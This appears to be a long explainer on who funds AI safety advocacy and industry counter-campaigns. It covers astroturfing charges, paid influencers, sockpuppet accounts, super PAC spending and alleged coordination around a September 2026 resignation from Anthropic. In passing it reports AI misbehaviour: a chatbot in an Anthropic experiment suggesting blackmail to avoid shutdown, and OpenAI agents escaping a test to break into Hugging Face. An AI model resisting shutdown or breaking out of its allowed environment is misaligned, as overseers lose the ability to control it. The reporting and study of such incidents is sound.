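Foundations commonly pay for reporting on subjects they care about. The Pulitzer Center has supported more than 15 projects on how climate change affects American coasts, and a fund for such stories will produce few about coasts that haven't changed. Donors also fund health reporting. The Examination's *Policies* explains how the nonprofit newsroom, which investigates threats to health, accepts donations while keeping donors out of its news decisions.

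Tarbell is closer to its donors than some of these programmes are. The news agency AP decides what it wants to cover and then looks for foundations that fund those areas. According to the Data-Driven Reporting Project's *Thirteen more investigative projects to receive financial and technical support*, a university journalism school makes the awards, and the funders, Google and Arnold Ventures, have no say in who the jurors are. Tarbell says its donors also stay out of individual awards. But Tarbell announces the subjects it wants to fund, and it came out of the same movement as its main donors.

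Other donors have tried to move AI coverage in the opposite direction. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists, with the stated aim of turning policy debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". That is at least as open an attempt to influence coverage as anything in Tarbell's appeals, and it would tend to reduce attention to extinction risk. The centre's AI Accountability Network also funds stories on subjects such as surveillance and the environment, with money from the Open Society Foundations and others, according to a notice titled *AI Reporting Grants*.

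AI companies fund newsrooms too. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that five local news organisations would each get $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years. One of them was The Philadelphia Inquirer, which has since reported on the donors behind AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. The Lenfest project is meant to help newspapers use AI rather than report on it, so it gives OpenAI less influence over which stories about AI get written. But the newspapers are still taking money from a company they cover, and OpenAI had already made this arrangement when it complained to NBC.

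## Are the public campaigns against AI fake grassroots movements?

A donor who pays a reporter's salary still needs an editor to run the story. Donors on both sides of the argument over AI now also pay for messages that reach the public directly, through online video-makers, protest groups and election advertising. The charge of astroturfing, which Sacks and his podcast co-hosts made in 2025, concerns this direct messaging.

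Astroturf poses as a citizens' movement and hides its backers, so any campaign can be judged by asking whether it hides who is paying, whether the payer dictates the message, and whether the supporters are real people who hold the view they express.

Money alone does not make a campaign astroturf. Suppose a brewery funds a Drinkers' League to fight a tax on beer. The League is an ordinary lobby with a wealthy backer if the brewery's name is on the letterhead and the members joined because they dislike the tax. But if the brewery hides its role and writes the members' letters for them, the League misleads people even though its members exist. Inventing members is worse still, because politicians treat the number of supporters as evidence. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University study of fake accounts that backed Republican candidates, found that the accounts rarely posted outright falsehoods.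 They seemed intended to make a view look more widely held than it was.

### Paid video-makers

In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a Washington Post report on AI safety groups that were recruiting people with large online audiences. One program, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, and 60% of their posts during that time had to be about AI's effect on society. The rule did not specify what opinion to express, and it covered automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly discusses AI and jobs.

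The fellows did hear one opinion often, though. At the closing event Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs a nonprofit that studies how AI might evade human control, advised them to drop the field's jargon. He had found that strangers in bars and airports wanted to hear more when he told them "I think we might all die." A creator who spends two months among people with this view may come to share it without being told to, much as a Tarbell fellow might. On the test, Frame's creators are real people and nobody seems to have dictated their views. The funding remains in doubt, because the report does not say who funds Frame or whether the fellows told their viewers about it.

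The Future of Life Institute is easier to judge because it advertises what it does. According to the application form for its digital media accelerator, it plans to spend $100,000 a month, and the institute said it had funded 30 projects since starting the programme in 2025. The news list with its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* also includes a "multimillion dollar" campaign for regulation, which the institute launched under its own name in February 2026. Anyone who looks can therefore find out that the institute is paying. But a viewer who comes across a funded video will only know about the money if the creator mentions it, and no one appears to have checked how many creators do.

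ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays to reach other people's audiences. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science series, drew 1.8 million with ControlAI as a sponsor. Critics can fairly say that hardly anyone sought out ControlAI's videos and that it got an audience by paying popular creators. But the group does not present those viewers as its supporters, and view counts don't measure whether they came away more worried.

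The payment evidently did not buy Green's agreement. He said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views. He had also interviewed critics of AI companies' hype on his personal channel without a sponsor. His statement does not settle who had final say over the sponsored episode, so the question about dictation remains partly open. ControlAI does well on the other two questions, because it talks freely about the sponsorship and running an advertisement does not involve faking a crowd.

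Audiences reward alarm whether or not a donor pays for it. Drew Spartz, who posts about AI safety to more than 300,000 YouTube subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. After it flopped, he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. People can reasonably complain that this is exaggerated, but the same complaint would apply equally to a creator with no outside money.

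### Humans First

The accusers have a much better case against Humans First, which launched in March 2026 and called itself a "nonpartisan social movement" for "everyday people". That month, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* cited incorporation papers showing that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal had registered the group in California. Both worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit that has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. According to The Dossier, the group's website did not mention either man, and its early Instagram posts showed almost nobody except staff of organisations close to effective altruism.

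Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirmed the connection, although Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Joe Allen, a former writer and editor for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, said that he began discussing the group with CAIS's leaders in the summer of 2025. People at CAIS then asked around for somebody to lead its conservative half. A former Tea Party organiser who now runs another AI safety group recommended Amy Kremer, another Tea Party veteran, who had helped to organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. CAIS also lent the new group its starting money. Movements often begin with a few organisers, but this one began with the staff of a research nonprofit rather than with everyday people. They chose the cause and registered the company before completing its leadership.

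In its early days, Humans First held nine town halls in under a month, four of them in Florida, according to Spitfire News. Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*. Kremer ran the conservative wing and the organiser Alexander McCoy ran the progressive one. In April the two wings split. Humans First became a group for "grassroots conservatives" chaired by Kremer, and the progressives were to set up their own organisation. In Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that the original idea was great in theory but that left and right "operate in completely different ways". In Transformer's view, the accusations about funding also played a significant part in the split.

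The Dossier took the change as an admission that Humans First was not a genuine movement, arguing that a real one could not switch from bipartisan to conservative over a weekend because its members would revolt. The argument has some merit, since Humans First does not seem to have had members with any say in the decision. But The Dossier was wrong that the switch caused no internal backlash, because Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left over it.

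There is much less evidence for The Dossier's larger claim, that Humans First exists to bring in censorship. In May the group published a letter, signed by Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists, asking the president to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. A critic could reasonably object to giving any government that power, but it is different from deciding what a chatbot may say. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is not neutral. He advises Innovation Council Action, and Transformer counts him among the "accelerationists", who want as few limits on AI as possible. But his account of the incorporation papers was correct.

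Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Dustin Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. "I don't know who he is." That may be true of direct gifts, but she later told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid its loan from CAIS, and she would not say how large the loan was. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. If CAIS relied partly on Moskovitz's grants, he helped make the loan possible, even if Kremer did not know who he was.

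It is easier to check whether the supporters are real, because reporters could attend the rallies. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) described plans for rallies in at least 13 places on 18 July. Transformer's reporter went to one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and found more than 30 people holding signs in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and they objected to a data centre that the company CoreWeave planned to build nearby. A local organiser, Renee Spaziani, had got involved after seeing a Facebook advertisement, but Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for it.

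Hardly anyone at the protest knew more about Humans First than its name. The group had announced a national day of protest and invited existing local groups to sign up, so the protesters were real but came through other groups. An opponent claimed that protesters in one of Humans First's photographs were AI-generated, apparently incorrectly. Others have said that China pays for the opposition to data centres. NPR's report on that theory, in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign "remains thin" and that many of the wealthy people promoting the theory had money in AI.

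Humans First fails on the question of who pays. It presented itself as a citizens' movement without making clear that CAIS had built it, and it still will not give the size of the loan. It passes on supporters, though it borrowed them. Its message is harder to judge. CAIS's policy lead, speaking for himself, said the group was aligned with CAIS's mission, but Allen has never believed that AI will bring collective ruin, and Kremer said she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier. There is no sign that anyone tells them what to say. When it launched in March, Humans First was close enough to the definition of astroturf for the accusation to be fair, though it is less fair to the people who stood in the rain in Kenilworth.

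Humans in Control, a similarly named group that also began in January 2026, has tried to avoid the problem. It openly describes how its paid staff recruit and train volunteers, who then recruit others. Its published policy is to accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. It also admits that volunteers might campaign for things that do nothing about the risks it cares about, and says it manages this through training and agreed messages. This gives the group some control over the message, but anyone can read about it before joining. The group says it is too early to know whether the volunteers will build teams that last without staff.

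### Build American AI

The industry's campaigners have used similar methods, and the available evidence suggests some have gone further. In spring 2026, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliate of the super PAC network Leading the Future, offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. She described the campaign in WIRED that May, and Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes her account. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. A staff member at the agency said the aim was to shift public debate subtly.

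The creators were given arguments to use. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists the themes as jobs, data privacy and national security. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says that the agencies looked for creators with "left-of-center" audiences and that the resulting advertisements did not disclose who was behind them. The agencies, like CAIS in its search for a conservative voice, wanted someone their intended audience would not suspect.

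Frame and Build American AI both offered to pay for content, but Frame's fellows only had to talk about AI and could say what they liked, while Build American AI was offering to pay for a particular conclusion. If the Tech Oversight Project is right about disclosure, the campaign falls short of a real grassroots movement because it did not properly disclose who was paying and because it set the message. Its public support is also doubtful, since the creators are real people but viewers cannot tell whether they believe what they have been paid to say.

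The source of Build American AI's money is in dispute. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or the super PAC Leading the Future and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". But in June Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, according to Obsolete. OpenAI denied it again. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given heavily to Leading the Future, in what the company calls a personal capacity. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up the super PAC. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman. Outsiders cannot easily check, because a nonprofit of this kind usually does not have to name its donors.

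Shortly before Lorenz's article appeared, Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog called the Midas Project, reported that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it appeared "a third-party vendor used [the platform] without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract. That could well be true, since political groups hand a lot of work to contractors, and contractors cut corners. But a group that pays others to shape opinion should know how they do it, and the explanation does not apply to the agency that was recruiting influencers for Build American AI.

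Lorenz and Johnston then made a more serious allegation in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, which linked the super PAC to several sockpuppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be somebody else. One, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed incorporation papers in Nevada. At first it posted ordinary jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning in public, it switched to posting constantly about AI and quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

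Some of Jonathan Doomer's posts were violent. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", two weeks before someone attacked Sam Altman's home. Industry figures, including Lehane, blamed that attack on the inflammatory language of "doomers". If people working for the industry's super PAC wrote the post, they were creating the kind of rhetoric that its allies then held against the safety movement. This would differ from the astroturfing in the Clemson study, where accounts exaggerated support for their own side, because Jonathan Doomer would have made the opposing side look dangerous.

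The dates alone cannot prove this. Many people began arguing about AI in the autumn of 2025, so a new account could appear in the same month as a new lobby group by chance. It is much less likely to be a coincidence that two accounts took up the subject on the same day and then started a feud, but this is stronger evidence of a single operator than of who was paying. A payment or login record would settle the matter. Johnston also opposes the companies concerned for a living.

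Others have repeated the story in stronger terms. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states as fact that Leading the Future "funded" the accounts, while Lorenz and Johnston wrote that it was "linked" to them. It also reports that people affiliated with the super PAC, including its leader, Josh Vlasto, did nearly all the sharing of the accounts' posts. The link is still a suspicion, though a well-supported one. If it is real, the two accounts fail every part of the test.

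An earlier report by Johnston warrants more caution. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China, in posts that looked suspiciously alike. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, took the similarities as a hint that someone had organised the effort and asked whether the influencers were being paid, but he did not identify a payer. Similar wording is no better evidence of a common plan here than it is among AI safety groups.

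### The election money

Most of the money in this fight has gone into elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state laws, has to disclose its donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks buy advertisements, and neither depends on posing as a grassroots movement.

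Voters can look up the donors behind these advertisements but may still have little reason to do so. Both networks work through committees with names like Think Big and Defending Our Values, which don't indicate that AI is the issue. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant never mentioning AI. The method comes from the cryptocurrency industry, which used it in 2024, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces some of the same consultants from one campaign to the other.

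The records also have gaps on both sides. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and the super PAC did not respond to The Intercept's questions. Anthropic is by far the largest known donor to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. Such gifts can still free up other money for campaigns.

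Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two networks as one problem. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave before the midterms to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, its term for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. The center, a campaign finance watchdog, applies "influence operation" to the AI industry, including both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks used the same phrase for the effective altruists.

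Totals for each network vary with the date and the method of counting. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* gives the sum Leading the Future had announced by April, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives Public First Action's total in September. The fairest comparison of spending is CNBC's count of federal filings, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* has later figures, but its total for Public First comes from the group itself, and its figure for Leading the Future is only a minimum.

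| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First and allies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Over $140 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | Blaze Media; Scripps News |
| Spending on federal races, to 20 October 2026 | About $34 million | About $39 million | UA.News |
| Midterm spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |

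Leading the Future raised far more, but Public First spent roughly 15% more by either count. The difference in spending comes from one contest, June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost. Leading the Future then put most of its general-election money into safe seats and finished with a little over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. These figures don't account for more than $60 million of its announced total. Some of that may be pledges that donors never paid, and some may have gone to staff, state races or its nonprofit.

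The table also understates the industry's side because it leaves out Meta's own committees. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta had set aside $65 million for state contests, more than Public First says it spent on all of the midterms. Half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised came from a company that sells AI, so the safety side's network does not fit well with the story that philanthropists who want to stop the technology are behind it.

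## Was the September 2026 alarm planned in advance?

Within ten days in September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed banning superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei and three rival chief executives called for a slowdown. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, argued that these events were too orderly to be chance and accused effective altruists of "a premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

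Most versions of the coordination claim only list grants. The Review names people, traces their careers and gives some times to the minute, so readers can check its case piece by piece. Each piece is evidence of a secret plan only to the extent that it would be surprising without one.

### The order of events

The table follows the Review's chronology and adds the two bills, which its article leaves out.

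| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | About 1,300 employees of American AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page investigation of the break-in |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
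| 8 September | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduces a British bill to ban it; that evening in California, Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

The Review calls the break-in a "standalone cybersecurity incident" that effective altruists then manipulated. It does not allege that anyone arranged the break-in. Any plan must therefore have begun after 21 July or consisted of waiting for something alarming to happen.

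Advocates of a slowdown were more or less waiting in public for something alarming to happen. In February, Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* had asked Britain to lead the world towards a pause. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reported that in June Anthropic proposed a way to enforce and monitor an optional slowdown. On 9 July, before the break-in, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A campaigner who has spent years asking for sprinklers in hotels will have a bill ready when a hotel burns down. Having a proposal ready is premeditated in a sense, but it doesn't take a conspiracy to explain it.

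Members of Congress were also reacting before Coxon became publicly known. In August, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*. On 3 September, when he and Sanders announced their proposed ban, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a separate Stop Rogue AI Act. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). After Coxon resigned, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen both wrote to OpenAI and cited the Hugging Face attack. Boston 25 News carried a report suggesting that Coxon's warning had also influenced lawmakers.

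The Review puts more weight on an earlier bill. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's 2025–26 campaign and the largest to Obernolte's. Obernolte was revising an existing text, and Sobel had already proposed a kill switch in Britain, so two days is less surprising than it would be for a new idea. Lieu and Obernolte also led the House task force on AI in 2024, so one would expect them to write the first bills and to be the members an AI company would most want to support.

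### Funders, employers and spouses

The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", Guidelight AI Standards and the advocacy group Encode AI. The Review traces both to effective altruism.

The ties are real for Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders. Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The Review pads its list of ties by mentioning that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which had stopped operating more than a year before Hedley's time at Longview.

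The evidence on Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is weaker. He once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder the Review calls a "fellow effective altruist". The institute promotes technological progress, so a job there is weak evidence of a plot to slow technology down. In April Adler gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, the network Anthropic backs. The donation shows that he favoured regulation three months before the break-in, a view he had no obvious reason to hide.

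The Review wrongly states that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads two of Encode's donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn was one of the institute's five founders, but two of the others, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have run it. The description is more accurate for the fund, since Tallinn supplies most of its money, though a panel of advisers recommends the grants. The mistake makes it look as if one man controls both donors. They do still belong to the same small community, so the Review's basic point about Encode's funding holds.

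Someone had to collect the signatures of some 1,300 people at competing companies, and the organisers disclosed who had helped, so these biographies were not needed to show that the letter was organised. The Review presents no evidence of a hidden plan, such as a message showing that the nonprofits were following instructions or had misled the people who signed.

The ties behind the August investigation are closer. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015 and built METR inside an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once roomed with Amodei. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three authors the Review names, is married to Christiano and used to work at Coefficient Giving. Her co-authors, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, both came through organisations that the movement's donors fund. The Review adds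 that Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's founder, used to date Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over the collapse of FTX, but that relationship seems irrelevant to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI, which is outside this circle, also investigated the break-in and published a detailed report. The company had good reason not to make its own agents look worse than they were.

These ties are weak evidence of a plan, mainly because such ties are so easy to find. AI companies hire many gifted mathematicians, who tend to have met each other. Hindustan Times' profile of Coxon, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, contains several ties that the Review missed. As a teenager, Coxon was on Britain's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of its six members later worked for AI companies, and one of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic for METR in late August, around the time METR published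 its report. In London, Coxon went to parties on the same rooftop as a man who now leads a team at Anthropic, and the woman who became Amodei's chief of staff once stopped by the building.

### Coxon's first half-hour

The Review's best evidence concerns the evening of 8 September, when Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. By the Review's timing, The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before the posts. His X account was less than a week old, with no followers and no previous activity. Yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.

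People do not usually stumble on an empty account that quickly. Calvin and Kokotajlo could have read the Journal's interview and gone looking for the thread, but more likely they knew it was coming. Coxon's comments in the Hindustan Times profile also suggest this. He said he decided on his own to leave the industry, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who, according to the profile, quickly amplified his statements. So the Review is right that the publicity was prepared.

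The details look like ordinary media work. Reporters often agree to an embargo, receiving a story early and holding it until a set time. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Journal's article, gives Coxon's reasons at some length and notes that Anthropic had not immediately commented. A reporter must have spoken to him before the thread appeared. If he and the newspaper had agreed on a time, an 18-minute slip is believable. The Review's article includes no explanation from the Journal, Encode or Guidelight.

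The empty account also has an ordinary explanation. Coxon had little online presence, so he needed an account to resign publicly. If people had been preparing a campaign since July, they would have had time to get him some followers.

It is harder to say whether someone else planned the resignation itself, since only Coxon's word supports his claim that he decided alone. His last weeks at the company seem to fit that claim. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reported that he moved from training models to safety research a week before he left, and that he gave up equity that was two months from vesting. If the Review is right about the age of the account, he opened it within days of starting the new job. This sequence looks more like a recent decision than the final step of a long plan.

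Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, gives a less friendly account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but describes him as a long-time doomer who went to work for the big companies and then chose when to raise the alarm, with help from a network experienced in handling the media.

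Part of this is right. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's warning about AI that escapes human control, while still at school, and he later joined London's "rationalists", an intellectual community with a strong interest in reasoning. The press story of a programmer who suddenly took fright omits this history. But a former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher", and when a friend urged him to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous, he stayed. He spent three years making the models more capable, which would be strange work for an infiltrator. Someone who has worried about AI since his schooldays may also have friends who share that worry, and may ask them for help when he quits, without having planned it years before.

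paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog, reported that the thread had 169 million views after five days, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation thread by Jan Leike of OpenAI. The Review counted 27 members of Congress among those who reposted it. Obsolete argued against the plot theory by saying that no astroturf campaign can get more than 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good answer to the claim that the network manufactured the reaction, but a weaker one to the Review's claim about the launch, since a well-prepared launch can still set off a real response. Coxon said the scale of the response surprised him.

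Some of that response came from inside the companies and did not help them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, said that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

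### Four chief executives

The Review's story ends with Amodei's essay, which he published once the congressional activity, the dissenting researchers and the press coverage were "all in place". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. The Review says such sudden agreement among rivals is hard to explain unless someone orchestrated it.

The alarm was less sudden than it looked. Hassabis had said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, as Hunt noted at the time. By the first days of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed giving the government some way to slow the industry down, and Altman had admitted in an interview that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". Amodei may well have shown the others a draft, since a call for rivals to act together is of little use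 if they reject it. That would be coordination among companies, but it would not show that a donor or a nonprofit had directed them.

The letter, Coxon's thread and the essay all use the word "pacing", but anyone could have picked it up from the letter, which had been public since July.

Coxon's thread also fits poorly with a campaign run on Anthropic's behalf, because he accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. Amodei answered, as quoted by paddo, that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but Amodei's essay set out a way to keep building. Some accusers reply that the regulation would favour the largest companies anyway, which is a claim about motive and does not show that anyone planned the resignation.

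### ControlAI and the two bills

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the American one. This is the clearest example of coordination that summer, but it does not appear in the Review's article.

RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presented this as a revelation, but its evidence was two published news reports. It quoted TIME's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), which described ControlAI as the group that "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". It also quoted Wired, which said ControlAI wrote the British text and named Tallinn as a supporter of the group. TIME published its article on the morning of 8 September, California time, hours before Coxon's thread.

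ControlAI had advertised its role for months. By late May, its *UK ASI Draft Bill* said that the group had written the text with help from parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and that lawmakers who supported its campaign would soon introduce it. ControlAI's *About Us* claimed credit for draft bills for both countries. By June, another page on the site invited any parliamentarian who wanted to "table our bill" to get in touch. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, ControlAI published it as its own work, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported.

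Sobel was an obvious sponsor. He had worked with ControlAI on his kill-switch proposal, an amendment that would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the collaboration. Sobel also wrote in an article that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation, and he thanked the group in the House of Commons.

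In the United States, ControlAI lobbied openly, as an ordinary lobby would. It has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, by its own count, and helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties.

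RedState also repeated a claim that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London". The claim overstates the TIME sentence it relied on, and the writer who made it corrected it in November. The bill's contents also cast doubt on it. Miotti described ControlAI's American draft as a ban on superintelligence that would let other AI development continue. The bill from Sanders and Casar would go much further, pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Companies that broke the law could face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

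The definitions also differ. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that the British bill covers systems that could seriously damage the country's security, while the American one covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Both bills aim for an international agreement, which is central to ControlAI's campaign. The word "consulted" seems roughly accurate for the American bill.

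Critics have a better complaint about disclosure, since neither sponsor's press material appears to have mentioned ControlAI's part. Interest groups often draft bills for legislators, but disclosure on a group's website is a poor substitute for a senator telling voters who advised him. ControlAI has also disclosed less about its funding than about its drafting. The accusers say its only publicly named funder is Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. That is a reason to ask for a full list of donors, but it doesn't establish that he chose the contents of either bill, and both bills would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

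Neither bill had much chance of becoming law. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely do. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. The American bill faced a Congress controlled by Republicans. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that current employees of AI companies had endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group and a Google DeepMind software engineer who thought "an existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

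A week after Coxon resigned, Miotti called the public outcry "a prime opportunity" to start working towards an international ban. Accusers can cite this as a frank statement that campaigners meant to use the moment. But in the same article he rejected the proposal to slow the race, which Amodei and the other chief executives wanted and which, according to the Review, everything had been leading up to. He wrote that merely slowing the race "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand".

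## Is public fear of AI manufactured?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and a few donors have spent more than $1 billion on the people who warn about it. Sacks inferred that the spending caused the unease. If he is right, polls and experiments should show that worry rose after the donors began spending, that it is highest where their campaigns run, that people mainly fear what the campaigns warn of, and that people who see the campaigns' messages end up more worried than similar people who don't.

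None of these tests is decisive, because frightening news and personal experience can produce some of the same patterns. But a campaign that had manufactured the alarm would be unlikely to fail most of them.

### When the worry rose

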